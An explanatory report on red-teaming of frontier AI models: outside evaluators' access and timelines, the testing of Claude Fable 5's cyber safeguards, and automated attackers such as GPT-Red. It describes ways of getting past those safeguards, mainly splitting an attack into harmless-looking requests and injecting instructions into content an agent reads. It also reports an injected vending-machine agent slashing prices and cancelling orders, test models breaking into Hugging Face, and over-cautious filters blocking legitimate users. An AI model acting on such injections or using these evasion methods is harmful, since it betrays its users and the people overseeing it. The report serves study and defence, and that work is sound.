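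Microsoft tried to recruit more widely in July 2026 by launching the External Red Team Alliance (Microsoft, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). The alliance funds existing research at 18 university labs on six continents. It also includes a network of specialists who will join Microsoft's tests where its own staff don't know enough about a language, region or technical field. Only the network resembles a campaign, because the gifts to labs have no conditions and so don't oblige anyone to test a Microsoft product. The gifts aren't always large; NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000.

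Labs have also tested each other's models, and a competitor has the expertise and equipment that many outsiders lack. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's public models, for which each had relaxed some of its outer safeguards. The models were already on sale, so the tests couldn't have influenced the decision to release them.

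### Choosing the version of the model

Testers often receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may differ from the version the lab releases. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, mainly by which protections are in place.

| What testers receive | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An unreleased model without safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do, in time to influence later training | How safe the released model will be, or the full extent of its abilities, because a model at this stage is hard to use |
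| An unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold, and which abilities the later stages of training have added | How safe the released product will be |
| An unreleased model with safeguards in the model and the system around it | Whether some of the outer protections work as well | The effect of measures that may still be missing, such as account bans and the detection of misuse |
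| The released product | How everything works together, including connected tools and enforcement | Anything in time to protect the first users |

No level is best for every purpose. Testing a very early model gives the lab more time to act on the findings, but they may be out of date by the time the model finishes training. Testing a finished product gives the most realistic results, but by then people are already using it.

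The version of a model that testers use can matter a lot, as an example from OpenAI shows. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But the model had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get a cautious upper limit, the score rose to 90%. An outside tester with access only to the version that refused could easily have concluded that the model knew less than it did.

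Labs can now get around this problem better with a helpful-only model than with the early snapshot in the first row. A helpful-only model has the skills of a finished model, but the lab trains it to comply without refusing. SecureBio ran biology tests on a helpful-only version of Astra, a pre-release version that could still refuse, and two versions with safeguards. This let SecureBio study the model's abilities and its protections separately.

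The 2024 table also has little information on how much testers can see of the safeguards, which has become an important part of access. The four firms that attacked Astra had what OpenAI calls grey-box access. Through a special testing connection, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack, which ordinary users can't see, and so could concentrate on the weak points. OpenAI argues that this makes weaknesses easier to find, so a failed attack is more reassuring than one by someone without that information. The argument is sound, but it also means that a successful attack can be less worrying, because a jailbreak found with inside information may be much harder for a stranger to discover.

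Test results go out of date, whichever version of a model testers attack. OpenAI described Astra as much harder to jailbreak than the model before it. Eleven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying it had adjusted the new models' refusals "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". So OpenAI couldn't assume that the September results still held for the November models, even though the models belonged to the same family.

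### Instructions, records and repeatable tests

Testers next need instructions. According to Ahmad and colleagues, these may describe the model's known strengths and limits, its existing safeguards, the harms to concentrate on and how to report results. If the lab wants to discover new risks, it keeps the instructions open so testers can explore. For a more structured test, it names the subjects and threat models in advance. Because wording alone can change the success rate, a lab should publish the instructions with the score. The Astra card describes the aim of the firms' work but doesn't reproduce their instructions.

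The interface affects the results too. Testers with access through code can send thousands of attacks automatically. The ordinary chat window is slower but shows what a real user would see. OpenAI has also used screens that show several answers to one prompt side by side, which makes it easier to tell whether a failure was a one-off. A screen built for labelling data leads testers through set tasks and produces tidy records, but gives them less room to explore and find something unexpected.

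Each tester then records what happened. A typical entry in an OpenAI campaign contains the prompt and the answer, or the whole conversation, plus the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for it. The reasons matter because two experts may rate the same answer differently. The paper warned in 2024 that this format would have to change as models began to hold longer conversations and use other software. For Astra, OpenAI asked the outside firms for the full sequence of steps in each attack so that its own staff could reproduce it.

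After the campaign, OpenAI's staff review the examples and decide which ones break an existing policy. This can be difficult when a tester has found behaviour that no rule covers, and the staff then have to decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. After GPT-4o imitated voices, for instance, OpenAI decided that the model should keep to its preset voices and built a test to detect any departure from them.

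Human red-teaming is slow and expensive, so labs try to turn its findings into tests that they can run again cheaply. OpenAI's work on DALL-E 3 shows the steps:

1. Human testers explored the system and found gaps in its protections, including ways to get sexually explicit images and images likely to spread misinformation.
2. OpenAI took their prompts as seeds, and GPT-4 wrote many more prompts like them.
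3. OpenAI ran the enlarged set through the language model that prepares requests for the image generator.
4. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether that language model had refused each bad request or rewritten it into something acceptable.

The company still works this way. Before releasing Astra, it reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which software engineers call regression testing, and found no significant loss of resistance. It also used a set of 1,810 prompt injections against AI agents, selected by Gray Swan from its Arena contests earlier in 2026. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over the harmful actions in the test.

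This is progress against known attacks. But the saved attacks are a static test set, and a skilled person who could study Astra's replies might find a new attack. A lab therefore needs to run new campaigns as well as keep adding to its library of old attacks.

### How long outsiders get

Outside testers have had between a few days and a few weeks with recent models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the most convenient list of these periods. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for it, and miclchen made spot checks and corrections. The list quotes the system cards and evaluators' reports, and it includes a warning to check the originals. The figures below are provisional and come from that list, except those for GPT-6 Astra. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

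| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
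| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 working days |

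The figure for Astra comes from SecureBio's disclosure, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five working days, and SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its assessment. It then got four working days, or six days including the weekend. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days.

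Some of these periods run from the day a tester first had access, and others count only the days of active work. For example, METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release but spent three weeks on the evaluation. The testers were also doing different jobs, so the table is not evidence of a steady decline.

Comparing the same tester at the same lab is fairer. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with its successor less than three months later. SecureBio had eight calendar days with GPT-5.5 and six with Astra. But METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week in early 2025 to three weeks that summer. The two recent falls fit with Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), in which some testers said they now had days where they used to have weeks. These falls aren't enough to establish a trend across the industry.

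Even the number of days in the table can overstate how much testing took place. Axios found that testers often share a single connection to the model, which accepts a limited number of requests, so they soon reach the limit and can't run large tests. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

Lack of time can limit an assessment or prevent one. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop and gave no formal assessment. UK AISI tested how well a monitor could follow Astra's reasoning but didn't complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. It noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

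OpenAI's best defense of short campaigns is that it uses many of the same firms for launch after launch. These firms already know its policies and safeguards, and they can improve their old attacks instead of starting again. That probably makes a short campaign against safeguards more productive than you would expect from its length. Experience helps less when a model has new abilities or behaves in a new way, because testers then have to design new experiments, as in Apollo's case.

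Evaluators can't easily insist on more time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because they give it access to unreleased models and free computing power. It says it takes no other payment from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that only a legal requirement would change the balance of power.

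Some evaluators think the last weeks before release are the wrong time to test. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests, long before the public could use it. If he is right, outside testers would need access throughout development, and a longer testing period just before release wouldn't solve the problem.

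Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive access like an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Critics objected to Accenture because it has a separate business promoting Anthropic's products to other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

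Access of this kind could largely remove the problem of a four-day window, but it is too new for anyone to know whether it will. An evaluator who works inside a company for months may also find it harder to stay independent.

### What the labs disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic give the most detail about their campaigns, but the detail is uneven. OpenAI's Astra card names SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, Apollo and UK AISI, and explains which versions some of them tested. Its passages on SecureBio don't give the number of days, so the public knows about the four working days only because SecureBio published the figure. The Anthropic cards that miclchen quotes give exact periods for the British and American government institutes, including the short ones. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 also covers outsiders' attacks on its safeguards.

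Google DeepMind has one entry in the same list, from early 2024. Outside groups that Google didn't name could send requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro and read its answers for "a number of weeks". Google DeepMind has also hired Irregular and Gray Swan, so outsiders have done more testing for it than the list shows.

The list has no entries for Meta, Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese lab because it includes only models with a published testing period, and the search found none for these companies. Someone may still have tested their models. Forbes names Meta, xAI and the Chinese company ByteDance as Gray Swan customers, which shows that all three have paid for outside help with security. But we can't tell from this which models Gray Swan attacked, whether it did so before release, or what it found.

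Neither source has information on other leading Chinese labs, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, so we can't tell whether they red-team their models or whether they do it as thoroughly as OpenAI. Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House pledge of September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but no Chinese lab did. The pledge covers future work, so signing it doesn't show that a lab has already tested its models.

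Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 is a rare documented case of an evaluator not completing an assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in its system card, though it could have left Apollo out. The disclosure is more useful to readers than a list of partners because it identifies a question nobody had answered when the model went on sale.

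## Expert attacks on safeguards: the testing of Claude Fable 5

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, five outside organisations and two groups of bounty hunters tried to break its safeguards against cyberattack. They tested nearly the same defences, but with very different methods and amounts of time. Anthropic describes all the attempts in one section of the model's system card, so this release is a good one to study in detail.

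### The defences and the tasks

Without its filters, Fable 5 would have the same hacking skills as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. The filters work in two stages. A probe first screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works). Suspicious traffic then goes to a classifier, which is itself a language model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

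To train the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden cyber exchanges and added variants that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most. It also used examples from its own automated attackers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps, because it thinks these tasks make widespread abuse possible.

The filters also block a lot of dual-use work, which could help defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic admitted in its launch announcement that it had tuned them cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests. Some of the robustness in the test results may therefore come from cautious tuning that also blocks legitimate users.

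When a tester can't get a model to write ransomware, the filters may have worked, or the model may be bad at writing it. To help distinguish these cases, Anthropic wrote realistic offensive tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. Fable 5 is more capable than either, so if it fails a task, it probably refused or was blocked. The tasks include exploiting software vulnerabilities, building ransomware and worms, and compromising a target system. They range from a few tool calls to long interactions.

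The drawback is that an attacker has little need for Fable 5 in tasks like these. Opus 4.6 has no filter that blocks cyber requests, so a criminal could use that instead. The tasks are stand-ins for harder attacks that only a model like Fable 5 could carry out, and the tests mostly rely on the assumption that filters that stop the easier work will also stop the harder work. This is plausible because a harder attack usually takes more steps, which gives the filters more to detect.

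Anthropic expects its classifiers to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and it promises to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. According to the launch announcement, Anthropic doubts that anyone can prevent every universal jailbreak, so it wants the remaining ones to be slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. It also keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to look for new attacks.

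That approach judges a safeguard by how much time, skill and repetition it takes to break, and Anthropic says it tried to measure this. Its definition of a jailbreak includes clever prompts, software that an attacker builds around the model, and systems in which several models work together. But it didn't specify what "hold up" means. A jailbreak that gets one question answered and one that runs a whole cyberattack are both failures of a kind, but the second is much more serious.

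### What the experts managed

| Testers | Model they attacked | Effort | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Single-turn jailbreak, with partial success on agentic tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an existing attack, and roughly five more on an automated one | An exploit for Firefox, plus several simpler tasks |
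| 10a Labs | Not stated; most testers had Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No success |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks; time not stated | 0% compliance |

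AISI got furthest with the version that the public would use. Its red-teamers combined manual and automated jailbreaking, and cybersecurity experts probed the model alongside them. Their first jailbreak got the model to answer single-turn requests (one message and one reply) on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They then extended it to agentic work, where the model sometimes completed several malicious steps, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. When Fable 5 went on sale, they were still making changes to the attack that they thought might achieve this.

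Long tasks are harder to jailbreak partly because the filters can block the attack at every step. An attack that gets past the filters 90% of the time on a single question would complete a 30-step task only about 4% of the time, if each step had the same odds and was independent of the others. Real steps aren't independent, so this is only a rough estimate.

Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. When Anthropic ran it on Fable 5, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. A filter that takes that long can still stop an attack lasting hundreds of turns, but it might miss a short one.

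This helps explain how AISI could have a working jailbreak within hours while Anthropic announced that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreaks "on long-form agentic tasks". AISI's first attack worked in more than one area of hacking, and some people might have called it universal if the model had been a chatbot that only answered questions. Anthropic used the word only for methods that work on long tasks, and acknowledged that AISI had made progress towards one. That usage is reasonable if large automated attacks are the main worry, but a single answer could still greatly help a capable hacker who is stuck on one difficult step.

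AISI also warned that its results were interim, that the testing window was compressed, and that its staff had to adapt their methods to long agentic tasks. It therefore said that the time it took doesn't measure how robust Fable 5's safeguards are compared with other models'. For instance, its earlier universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 doesn't prove that OpenAI's defences were weaker. As of November 2026, AISI's public list of red-team posts had no follow-up on Fable 5's safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether a few more days would have been enough.

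Trajectory Labs had more time, but it tested a variant of Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Anthropic gave this variant, which had safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, to most outside testers. Trajectory Labs found one strategy that got it to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, using custom software around the model and many repeated attempts. The lab had developed the attack against an earlier version of the safeguards, so the five days in the table cover only the work of adapting it. Its jailbreaks for the simpler tasks didn't work on other tasks.

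The company also tried Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that AISI had introduced in February 2026 for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The company found no universal jailbreak this way, but it did get some answers to single-turn requests and made limited progress on agentic tasks. Two separate teams therefore found the filters much easier to bypass on single questions than on long tasks.

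The Firefox exploit may be more worrying than it looks, because Opus 4.8, the substitute for Fable 5, was bad at that kind of work. In Anthropic's own Firefox test, run without safeguards, Opus 4.8 produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. If Trajectory Labs faced a similar task, its jailbreak succeeded with a model that would usually have failed even without safeguards, and the same method might have needed far fewer tries on Fable 5. But the substitution could also have made the attack easier. A probe reads the internals of one particular model, so Opus 4.8 needed a different probe from Fable 5, and Anthropic doesn't report which was harder to evade.

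10a Labs and ALICE ran weaker tests of the defences. 10a Labs concentrated on one task, creating ransomware, and used established jailbreaking techniques. Its most useful finding was that the classifiers reacted to the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together, and not just to risky keywords. ALICE found that the filters treated borderline dual-use requests inconsistently.

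Anthropic describes breaking its cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". This description fits the results on long tasks better than those on single questions. It is still unclear whether the safeguards met the several-day standard, because that depends on what counts as a break. They failed within hours if one answered question is enough. If only a universal jailbreak for long tasks counts, they held for as long as anyone tested them, but AISI, the only outside team with a stated time on Fable 5 itself, had spent little more than two days. Trajectory Labs spent its ten days or so on Opus 4.8.

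Readers also have to rely on Anthropic for much of this account, because the company quotes AISI's findings but summarises the other testers' findings itself.

### How much the bounties prove

Gray Swan ran both bounties with Anthropic on its Arena website. Participants worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They could write the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), send several prompts in one attempt, and use extra tools, including other companies' models. The main rule was that the model under attack had to do the key intellectual work. The rule stops participants from claiming a prize for another model's work, but a criminal has no reason to follow it.

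Both jailbreaks from the public bounty involved simpler tasks with plausible legitimate uses. They needed a new framing for the particular question, extra software around the model, or both. Such task-specific jailbreaks are much less useful than a universal one, because someone with ten tasks may have to do about ten times the work and Anthropic has ten chances to notice.

Two successes in 100,000 attempts is a rate of 0.002%, but this is not much use to a defender, who needs to know how long the first success takes because an attacker can reuse a jailbreak. Anthropic's estimate of 1,000 hours implies an average of 36 seconds per attempt, which is short for a task that may need many tool calls. Most attempts were probably quick tries that the filters cut off, unless people ran several at once.

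The crowd spent a thousand hours, or about 125 eight-hour days, many times what Trajectory Labs spent. Yet Trajectory Labs got an exploit for Firefox, while the crowd succeeded only on two simple tasks. The tasks and rules may have differed, so this isn't a fair comparison. Still, the results are consistent with a small team that builds its own software and learns from each failure achieving more per hour than a crowd whose members mostly start from scratch.

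Anthropic lists several limits on the evidence. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't connect their own programs to the model and run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to the point just before the filters blocked a conversation and try something else. Anthropic's own automated attacker could do that, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks. Both restrictions make a bounty harder than a real attack, which makes a clean result less reassuring. But a real attacker risks losing the account, which a bounty hunter presumably doesn't, and that makes the bounty easier.

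The private bounty avoided the problem of the substitute model, but it drew far fewer attempts. Anthropic required participants to be verified, and the programme was brief. With no successes in 2,000 submissions, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.15% if the submissions were independent, which they almost certainly weren't. The bound also describes an average submission, whereas Anthropic needs to know what the best attacker could do.

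The way testers are paid also matters. When a target is very hard, bounty hunters may earn nothing and leave, and an absence of successes is less informative when fewer people are trying. Anthropic seems to have anticipated this. It continued the private bounty as hourly paid work, because of the difficulty and to keep participants engaged.

The launch announcement is worded less carefully than the card. It reports that the bounty produced no universal jailbreaks "in over 1,000 hours of testing", which a reader would naturally take to mean hours spent on Fable 5. In the card, the 1,000 hours are those that participants in the public bounty spent attacking Opus 4.8.

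### Thirty public jailbreaks and a score of zero

The unnamed partner ran a simpler test, sending Fable 5 single-turn requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. It also tried 30 different public jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. The partner judged Fable 5's safeguards more robust than those of any other model it had tested, including Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

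The partner's result of zero shows only that those 30 methods didn't work on those requests. AISI attacked the same final safeguards, also with single-turn requests about offensive hacking, and got answers within hours, so single-turn attacks can work on Fable 5.

Public jailbreaks will probably fail against a new model from a leading lab, since the lab has had the chance to study them. Anthropic trained its classifiers on imitations of jailbreaks and aims to stay robust to all known attacks. It doesn't disclose whether its training examples included the partner's 30 methods. Even if they didn't, some examples were probably similar.

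The strictness of the filters probably helped as well. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, the day after launch, the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand over to Opus 4.8. A separate biology filter caused this, and Anthropic soon fixed the example. But if the cyber filter was similarly sensitive, many openly harmful requests would have triggered it however the partner disguised them.

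Thirty methods is also a small sample. Even if the partner had picked them at random from a much larger collection of public jailbreaks, a clean result would still be compatible with 9.5% of that collection working. AISI's team was an adaptive attacker, so it wasn't limited to that collection.

AISI and the partner didn't run a matched comparison, so their results can't show that human skill made the difference. They used different requests and may have defined success differently. Anthropic reports how long AISI spent, but not how long the partner spent or how many requests the partner sent. AISI also had its own automated methods, so its advantage could have come from its software, its experience or more time. To separate these explanations, someone would have to test a fixed list of attacks against a team of experts, using the same requests, the same version of Fable 5 and the same judge,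 and vary how long the experts had.

More narrowly, the result suggests that a portfolio builder could use free software to run a test much like the partner's, and that the test might well have given Fable 5 a perfect score even after AISI had found a way past its safeguards. A list like the partner's is still useful for comparing models, and a model clearly has a problem if well-known jailbreaks work on it.

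### What changed with Fable 5.1 and 5.2

After the launch, someone reported a way to bypass Fable 5's filters, and Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. In that model's system card, Anthropic changed what it counts as a serious break and how outsiders test for one.

The several-day standard no longer appears in the section on robustness. Anthropic now rates jailbreaks by severity, and reports no evidence of a "critical" one for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. This sensibly distinguishes a jailbreak that gets one question answered from one that serves as a tool for mass attacks. But severity depends partly on Anthropic's judgement, so outsiders will find it harder to check than a number of days, which they can easily compare with testers' reports.

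With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also began letting anyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because it thinks this mostly helps defenders. The filters still block the same work on compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers often don't have the source code. Some answers that would have counted as breaks in June were therefore acceptable in September.

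Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs attacked Fable 5.1 itself, so the doubt about testing a substitute model doesn't apply to their results. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It did report 11 possible breaks on four tasks, and Anthropic reviewed the transcripts.

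In one of the 11 sessions, the model had found and patched the vulnerability, which the rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the overall goal. When they did state the goal, the filters blocked the request. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four produced one, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

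It's hard to decide whether those four sessions count against the safeguards. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but it reports no test of this. An obvious test would be to give the same testers only the weaker model for the same number of hours. These exploits wouldn't have counted under the rules of the June bounty, because the model under attack hadn't done the key work, though a real attacker would only care that they worked.

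The split tasks also show a limit of 10a Labs' June finding. Classifiers that recognise an operation when enough of its pieces appear together have less evidence of it when someone spreads them across separate tasks.

10a Labs ran more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts against Fable 5.1 and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used Shade, its automated attacker, on tasks it had created independently. Shade's attacks produced no working exploit in 24 scenarios built around code with a known flaw. They also covered 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

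These numbers are more precise than most of those in the June card, but they come from a narrower range of testers. The section reports no bounty, nothing from ALICE and no attack by AISI on the safeguards. AISI's absence matters most, because its team had the most success against the final Fable 5 safeguards. Shade's failure on all 100 harmful questions doesn't show that Anthropic fixed the weakness AISI found, since Shade may never have tried a similar attack.

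Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi writes that the cyber safeguards are similar to those of Claude Opus 5.5 and that the model still falls back to Opus 4.8 when necessary.

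Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If so, most of the requests that are no longer blocked must have been safe to answer. This is quite possible, since few users are attackers and the earlier filters were deliberately cautious. But a count of blocks in ordinary use can't confirm it, because a skilled attacker's requests would make up a tiny share of the traffic. Help Net Security also reports that AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, but such tests don't measure how long its filters would last against experts.

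## How labs use AI systems to attack their own models

Expert red-teamers are scarce, and even Trajectory Labs spent only about ten days on safeguards like those of Claude Fable 5. An AI system can attack a model around the clock, and a lab can start running these attacks long before release. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published results from their own automated attackers.

### The loop

An automated attack involves an attacker, a target and a judge. Suppose the target is an assistant that reads email, and the lab wants to know whether a stranger could make it leak a private file. The lab gives the attacker that goal and tells it what it may control, such as the text of one incoming message. Then:

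1. The attacker writes a message.
2. The assistant reads the message and acts.
3. The judge checks whether the file left the user's account.
4. The attacker sees what happened and writes a different message.

The attacks continue until one works or the attempts run out. The lab keeps the successful attacks and can use some to train the next model to resist them and others as regression tests. It can also use them to improve the protections around a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company extended GPT-5.6's outer safeguards to cover more of the universal jailbreaks that its automated red-teaming had found.

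An adaptive attacker can use the model's response to revise its next prompt. The wording of a refusal may hint at what triggered it, and a partial answer hints at what to try next. When a model refuses a prompt from a static test set, the test just records the refusal and moves on to the next prompt.

An adaptive attacker sends different attacks to every model, so labs still need fixed lists of attacks to compare versions. The adaptive attacker is a good source of new attacks for these lists, since the old ones become less useful as newer models resist them. OpenAI dropped two of its earlier prompt-injection tests before GPT-6 Astra because recent models resisted almost everything in them.

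OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) gives an example of the loop. GPT-Red is the company's attacker model, and its target was a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see what the agent did after each attack. It then used its finished attack on the real machine. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. Because GPT-Red had practised on a copy, anyone watching the real machine would have missed most of the failed attempts, which might have served as a warning.

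These results are easy to assess because the price either changed or it didn't, so prompt injection is well suited to automation. Jailbreaks are harder to assess because the judge has to decide whether an answer would really help a criminal.

### Training GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which it competed against other models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defending models earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing the user's task. If defenders didn't have to finish the task, they could earn rewards by ignoring every email. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards, so GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

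Each practice scenario had its own threat model, which defined what GPT-Red could control and what counted as success. For example, GPT-Red might control a banner on a web page, part of a file, or the output of a software tool. OpenAI says this practice used computing power on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs (training done after a model's initial training on huge amounts of text). By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

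A capable model with good instructions can also write attacks without special training. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with one such model, GPT-5.5, on ten new data-theft scenarios against a coding agent. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used less text. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that attacking is a skill a model can learn, and not just a by-product of general ability. GPT-Red also did better than human red-teamers in a contest that a later section examines.

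The defenders gained too. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of injection that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and works less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. (In a direct injection, the user tries to override instructions from the developer. In an indirect one, the instructions are hidden in something the model reads.)

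A model can also get a better score by refusing more requests or by becoming less capable. OpenAI tested for both and reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and didn't start refusing legitimate requests.

### Why some attackers stay out of training

The 0.05% looks less impressive because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The model may have learned to resist manipulation in general or to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks, and testing it with more of those attacks can't easily show which. To find out, a lab needs a held-out attacker, one whose attacks it never uses for training.

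OpenAI used held-out attackers in both of its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra. The system card first describes a static test, in which attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote fixed prompts about biology, violence and cyberattack. Half the prompts in each subject came from a held-out attacker, one that had contributed nothing to the training data. Astra refused at high rates in every subject.

A test like this, with half familiar attacks and half new ones, is more informative when each half is scored separately. A model that refuses 90% of the attacks overall might have refused 90% of each half, or all of the familiar attacks and only 80% of the new ones. The second result would be much more worrying, because real attackers won't limit themselves to attacks in the lab's training data.

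The comparison with older models is also biased in Astra's favor. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often, but OpenAI notes that this is expected because the attackers had designed the prompts to get past earlier models. Attacks tuned to one model often work less well on another, so Astra would probably have refused more often than its predecessors on these prompts even if it were no more robust in general. The same bias may affect the figures in *Path to Astra*, where Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That gap is too wide to dismiss, but some of it may come from how OpenAI chose the attacks.

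The second test in the Astra card avoids much of this problem because the attackers could adapt to whichever model they faced, changing their strategy in response to its answers over several turns. OpenAI derived these attackers from its internal red-teaming exercises, kept them out of training, and describes them as quite different from the attackers it had trained Astra against. The judge scored each answer by whether it could meaningfully help with the harmful request.

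OpenAI then reported the worst result within a set number of attempts. With ten attempts, for example, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This strict standard is closer to what matters in practice, because an attacker who gets a dangerous answer on the tenth try has still succeeded. Astra did better than earlier models.

OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to ChatGPT users in October. Both also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget OpenAI tried, according to 鲍's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. They were weaker than Astra against indirect prompt injection. Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks in OpenAI's automated test, GPT-6 Sol 97.13% and Luna 95.80%. If the tests were the same, GPT-6 Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra, even though OpenAI used the GPT-Red method for both.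 A lab can't assume that its smaller models, which many more people may use, will score as well as its biggest one.

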